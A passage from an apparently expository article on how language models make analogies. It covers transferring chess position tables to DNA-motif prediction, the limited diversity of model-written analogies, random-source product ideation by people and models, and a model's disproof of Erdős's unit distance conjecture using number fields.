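| A piece is worth more on some squares than on others | A motif has more effect at some positions than at others |
| One table of values for the opening and one for the endgame | One set of weights for the ends of the strand and one for the middle |
| The program blends the two tables according to how far the game has gone | The program blends the two sets according to the distance from the middle |

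The first three rows state the analogy, and the last two give the method it transfers. The mapping breaks Gentner's one-to-one rule because a position in the strand corresponds to both a square and the stage of the game, which are separate things in chess. The method can still work, since a prediction only has to fit the data, but this part of the method doesn't follow from the analogy.

A simple linear model made better predictions with the chess-style tables in 11 of 12 tests. When the researchers also gave it counts of short motifs, it beat the best published result in three tests and tied it in one. The three winning margins were small compared with the variation between runs.

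The other three solutions also gave usable results:

| Problem | Source of the analogy | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how differently single cells respond to a chemical | Consumers who react differently to the same economic policy | Treat the population as a mixture of subgroups | Error in the predicted spread of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13 |
| Find which signals between cells have an effect | A radio receiver that picks out a signal from noise | Compare the response with background activity | Best of 15 methods on one of two measures |
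| Measure how one half of the brain influences the other | Traffic between computer networks | A statistical test for causes in data over time | About as good as the existing method (correlations of .335 and .317 with behaviour) |

These results show that some of the model's suggestions work, but not how many, because the researchers implemented only one promising solution per problem and none from the simpler methods. The problem statements also contained part of the answer. The one about oligonucleotides, for example, described the task as encoding motifs together with their exact positions, which is the relation that chess supplies. The researchers replaced the models in the search step with a research tool, Perplexity Deep Research, because the models had invented papers and code.

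### Ten analogies, two or three subjects

The first analogy that comes to mind isn't always enough. James Clerk Maxwell drew on both fluids and mechanical systems while working out the theory of electromagnetism. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*. They tested how varied models' analogies are when the models only have to write them. The study covered five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.5, and five small open ones, using sentences from the stories in AnaloBench and two collections of metaphors. Each model wrote ten analogies for every sentence, and GPT-4o-mini grouped the analogies by subject.

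Even when prompted to be creative and diverse, models usually wrote ten analogies that fell into only two or three groups. Grok 4.5 did best, with 3.5 groups. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the analogies were repeatedly about books and quiet rivers. Using several models may not help much, since some favour the same subjects. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of texts are distributed alike, the analogies of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72.

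For all five small models and all three datasets, the prompt for diversity produced more groups than the plain prompt, but GPT-4o-mini rated the analogies lower for quality. On the AnaloBench sentences, Llama 3.1 8B went from 2.1 groups to 3.2, while its quality score fell from 4.66 to 4.18 out of 5.

The repetition may be less serious than it looks. The published prompts ask for one analogy at a time, so here too a model probably couldn't see its earlier answers. The study also didn't compare models with people. The results are good evidence that a model's first choice is predictable, but weaker evidence that it can produce few others.

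### People and models with a random source

Another way around the problem is to supply a random source. Liu and colleagues asked 140 people and seven models to invent new features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack or a car. In one condition, they received a random source, such as a cactus or a pickle, described one of its properties and turned that property into a feature. In the other, they started from a user need. The model o3 rewrote all 2,800 ideas in the same plain style, without mentioning the source, and about 1,000 people rated them from 1 to 5.

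A random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The models' ideas were more original than people's with or without one, and on average the source didn't help the models. With a random source, they scored between 3.02 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 3.83 (o3). The source did help the two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, when it was far from the product in meaning. Their scores rose by 0.12 points for the more distant half of the pairs and 0.24 points for the most distant tenth.

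People's most original ideas were often useless. Among the top tenth of ideas from random sources, people's ideas matched the models' for originality but scored 0.81 lower for usefulness. One person proposed a green desk, based on a pickle, that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. The idea scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

Liu and colleagues think people tended to carry over the look of the source, while models tended to carry over a mechanism or principle. The first author rated all 1,400 ideas based on random sources on a scale from 1 (only the look) to 5 (only a mechanism or principle). People's ideas clustered at the low end and the models' at the high end. For a car inspired by a pickle, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. For a backpack inspired by a cactus, people proposed thorns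 to deter thieves, while a model proposed fins that collect drinking water from the air. Among people's ideas, each extra point on this scale was associated with a usefulness score 0.21 higher and an originality score only 0.06 higher.

The scoring is the weakest part of this evidence. The study reports no second scorer. The thorny backpack is also a doubtful example of copying only surface features, because thorns protect a cactus in much the same way. The instruction to start from a "property" may also have led people to focus on appearance. The difference in usefulness is more reliable because separate raters judged it.

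Liu and colleagues consider three explanations. The simplest is that people made little effort. To test this, they told several models to answer like a lazy human, and the models' ideas became shorter but still carried over functions. When told to answer like an artist attentive to appearances, the models proposed pickle-green cars. A prompt can therefore change what a model attends to, but we can't infer from this how hard the people tried. Paying some of them more, or giving them more time, would be a better test.

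The second explanation is breadth of knowledge. The three open models learned from 15 to 18 trillion tokens, which the researchers equate to 6,600 to 7,900 human lifetimes of language. A person who knows one source well knows little about most of the others. Broader knowledge may explain the brine capsules, but it hardly explains the backpack, because most people know that a cactus stores water.

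The researchers' third explanation is that people have seen and tasted pickles far more often than they have read about how pickling works, whereas models know pickles mainly from text, which describes what things do. They support this with studies in which adults blind from birth listed fewer perceptual features of objects, and more functions, than sighted adults. The explanation fits the cactus as well as the pickle, but the experiment didn't test it.

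This pattern is the reverse of that in the story tests, where surface similarity misled GPT-4 but hardly affected people. Choosing between finished stories is a different task from inventing a feature, and skill at one is evidently a poor predictor of skill at the other.

### Borrowed methods in mathematics

The clearest cases of a model applying a method from one field to another come from mathematics, where others can check every step. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a unit square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős got more pairs from a grid by using a longer distance. Every point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$, because 65 equals both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about $8n$ pairs. Numbers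 with more such sums give more pairs but need larger grids, so the total grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many $n$, the model's arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

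The method comes from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary integers. If the grid point $(a, b)$ stands for the number $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1, Erdős's grid becomes one such extension, the Gaussian integers. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger and larger extensions.

| Erdős's grid | The model's construction |
|---|---|
| The Gaussian integers | Number systems of higher and higher degree |
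| Many grid points at the same distance from a given point | Many numbers of size exactly 1 |
| More and more primes as the grid grows | A fixed set of primes that split into more factors as the degree grows |
| A grid in the plane | A grid in many dimensions, projected onto the plane |

This works only if the root discriminant, which measures how spread out the numbers in a system are, stays bounded as the degree rises. Number theorists already knew from a theorem by Golod and Shafarevich that infinite towers of such systems exist. Without that fact, the analogy with Erdős's grid would have failed.

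Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. Their paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the explanation. OpenAI chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions, but nobody suggested the method, and the model's reasoning includes the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look."

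Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, explains in the *Remarks* why people had missed the idea. To find it, someone had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough class field theory to see that the right ones existed. Only the last condition is knowledge of the source. The other three concern the willingness to look there. Bloom thinks the model succeeded partly because it kept going where a person might have given up.

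The two fields were closer to each other than chess and drug design are, though. Erdős's construction already used number theory, and Bloom calls the new construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's. Mathematicians had also used the same towers to build codes and pack spheres.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring such a leap by the hints an expert would need. If $k$ is the length of the hints in bits and $t$ is the time needed to complete the proof with them, the difficulty is roughly

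$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. For this proof, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and later suggest number systems of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, and much shorter than for the human proof that settled Erdős's closely related problem about distinct distances.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes a smaller transfer, made by an internal version of Google's Gemini. A Steiner tree is the shortest network that connects a set of points, and it may add junctions anywhere in space. The researchers wanted to show that a certain rearrangement that makes all the points equally far apart never makes the network longer. The rearrangement increases no distance between the points, but it doesn't determine where the junctions should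 go. The model used Kirszbraun's theorem, which extends any such rearrangement to the whole of space without increasing any distance. The extension also moves the junctions, so no link gets longer.

People guided this work more closely. Woodruff and colleagues write that a model rarely solves a deep problem in one attempt, and they recommend splitting up the problem, pointing out mistakes and giving the model an outline of the proof. Several of these researchers also helped to build the models. *Yanasse* (2026) describes a project that aims to find such transfers systematically by treating the search for a proof technique in a distant area of mathematics as a problem of analogy.

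### Who decides that an analogy is good?

Most tests of analogy are flawed if the answer was already in the training text. To test whether a model can invent an analogy, the training text must include the method, because a model can only borrow what it has read about, but not the connection between that method and the problem. The unit distance proof meets this condition because the problem was still open. Alon and colleagues trace most of the proof's ingredients to named earlier work and identify one new ingredient, which is letting the degree of the number systems grow.

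For everyday analogies, the condition is harder to check. Yuanhao Shen and colleagues gave the leading models the beginnings of AnaloBench sentences and asked for the rest. Even with 80% of the text, the best model reproduced only 14%, so the models had probably not memorised the dataset. But a model that has never seen the dataset could still know some of its analogies from elsewhere. For example, comparing a person to a book that nobody should judge by its cover is a cliché.

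Novelty is also partly a matter of opinion. When Shen, Druckmann and Zou tested their automatic judge on 98 ideas for research on language, two experts agreed with each other only 57% of the time. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched the experts' average view 63% of the time, which supports using it in place of an expert.

Soundness is easiest to check for proofs. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version of the unit distance proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof assumes two earlier results, which the researchers compared with the original papers by hand. Outside mathematics, judging an analogy requires knowledge of both fields, which few people have. The raters in the biomedical study were told that they didn't need to be experts in every field and that a quick scan of an analogy was often enough. Their agreement on how deep the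 matches went was slightly below chance.

Rewarding originality can make ideas less sound. In the study of product ideas, originality and feasibility correlated negatively (−.74). Willingness to invest correlated mainly with usefulness (.71) and much less with originality (.23). The raters were laypeople who imagined themselves as judges of business pitches, and a remote idea can look impossible until someone finds a way to build it.

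An analogy can be useful without being new. Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies*, gave people analogies written by a language model as they reformulated a problem. The median helpfulness rating was 4 out of 5, and in about 80% of cases people visibly changed how they framed the problem. Raters marked up to a quarter of the model's outputs as potentially harmful, mostly because the content might upset people.

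Bloom asks whether the disproof helps mathematicians understand the subject better, and his answer is "a moderated yes". It shows that number theory is much more useful to discrete geometry than people suspected, but it adds no powerful new geometric tools.
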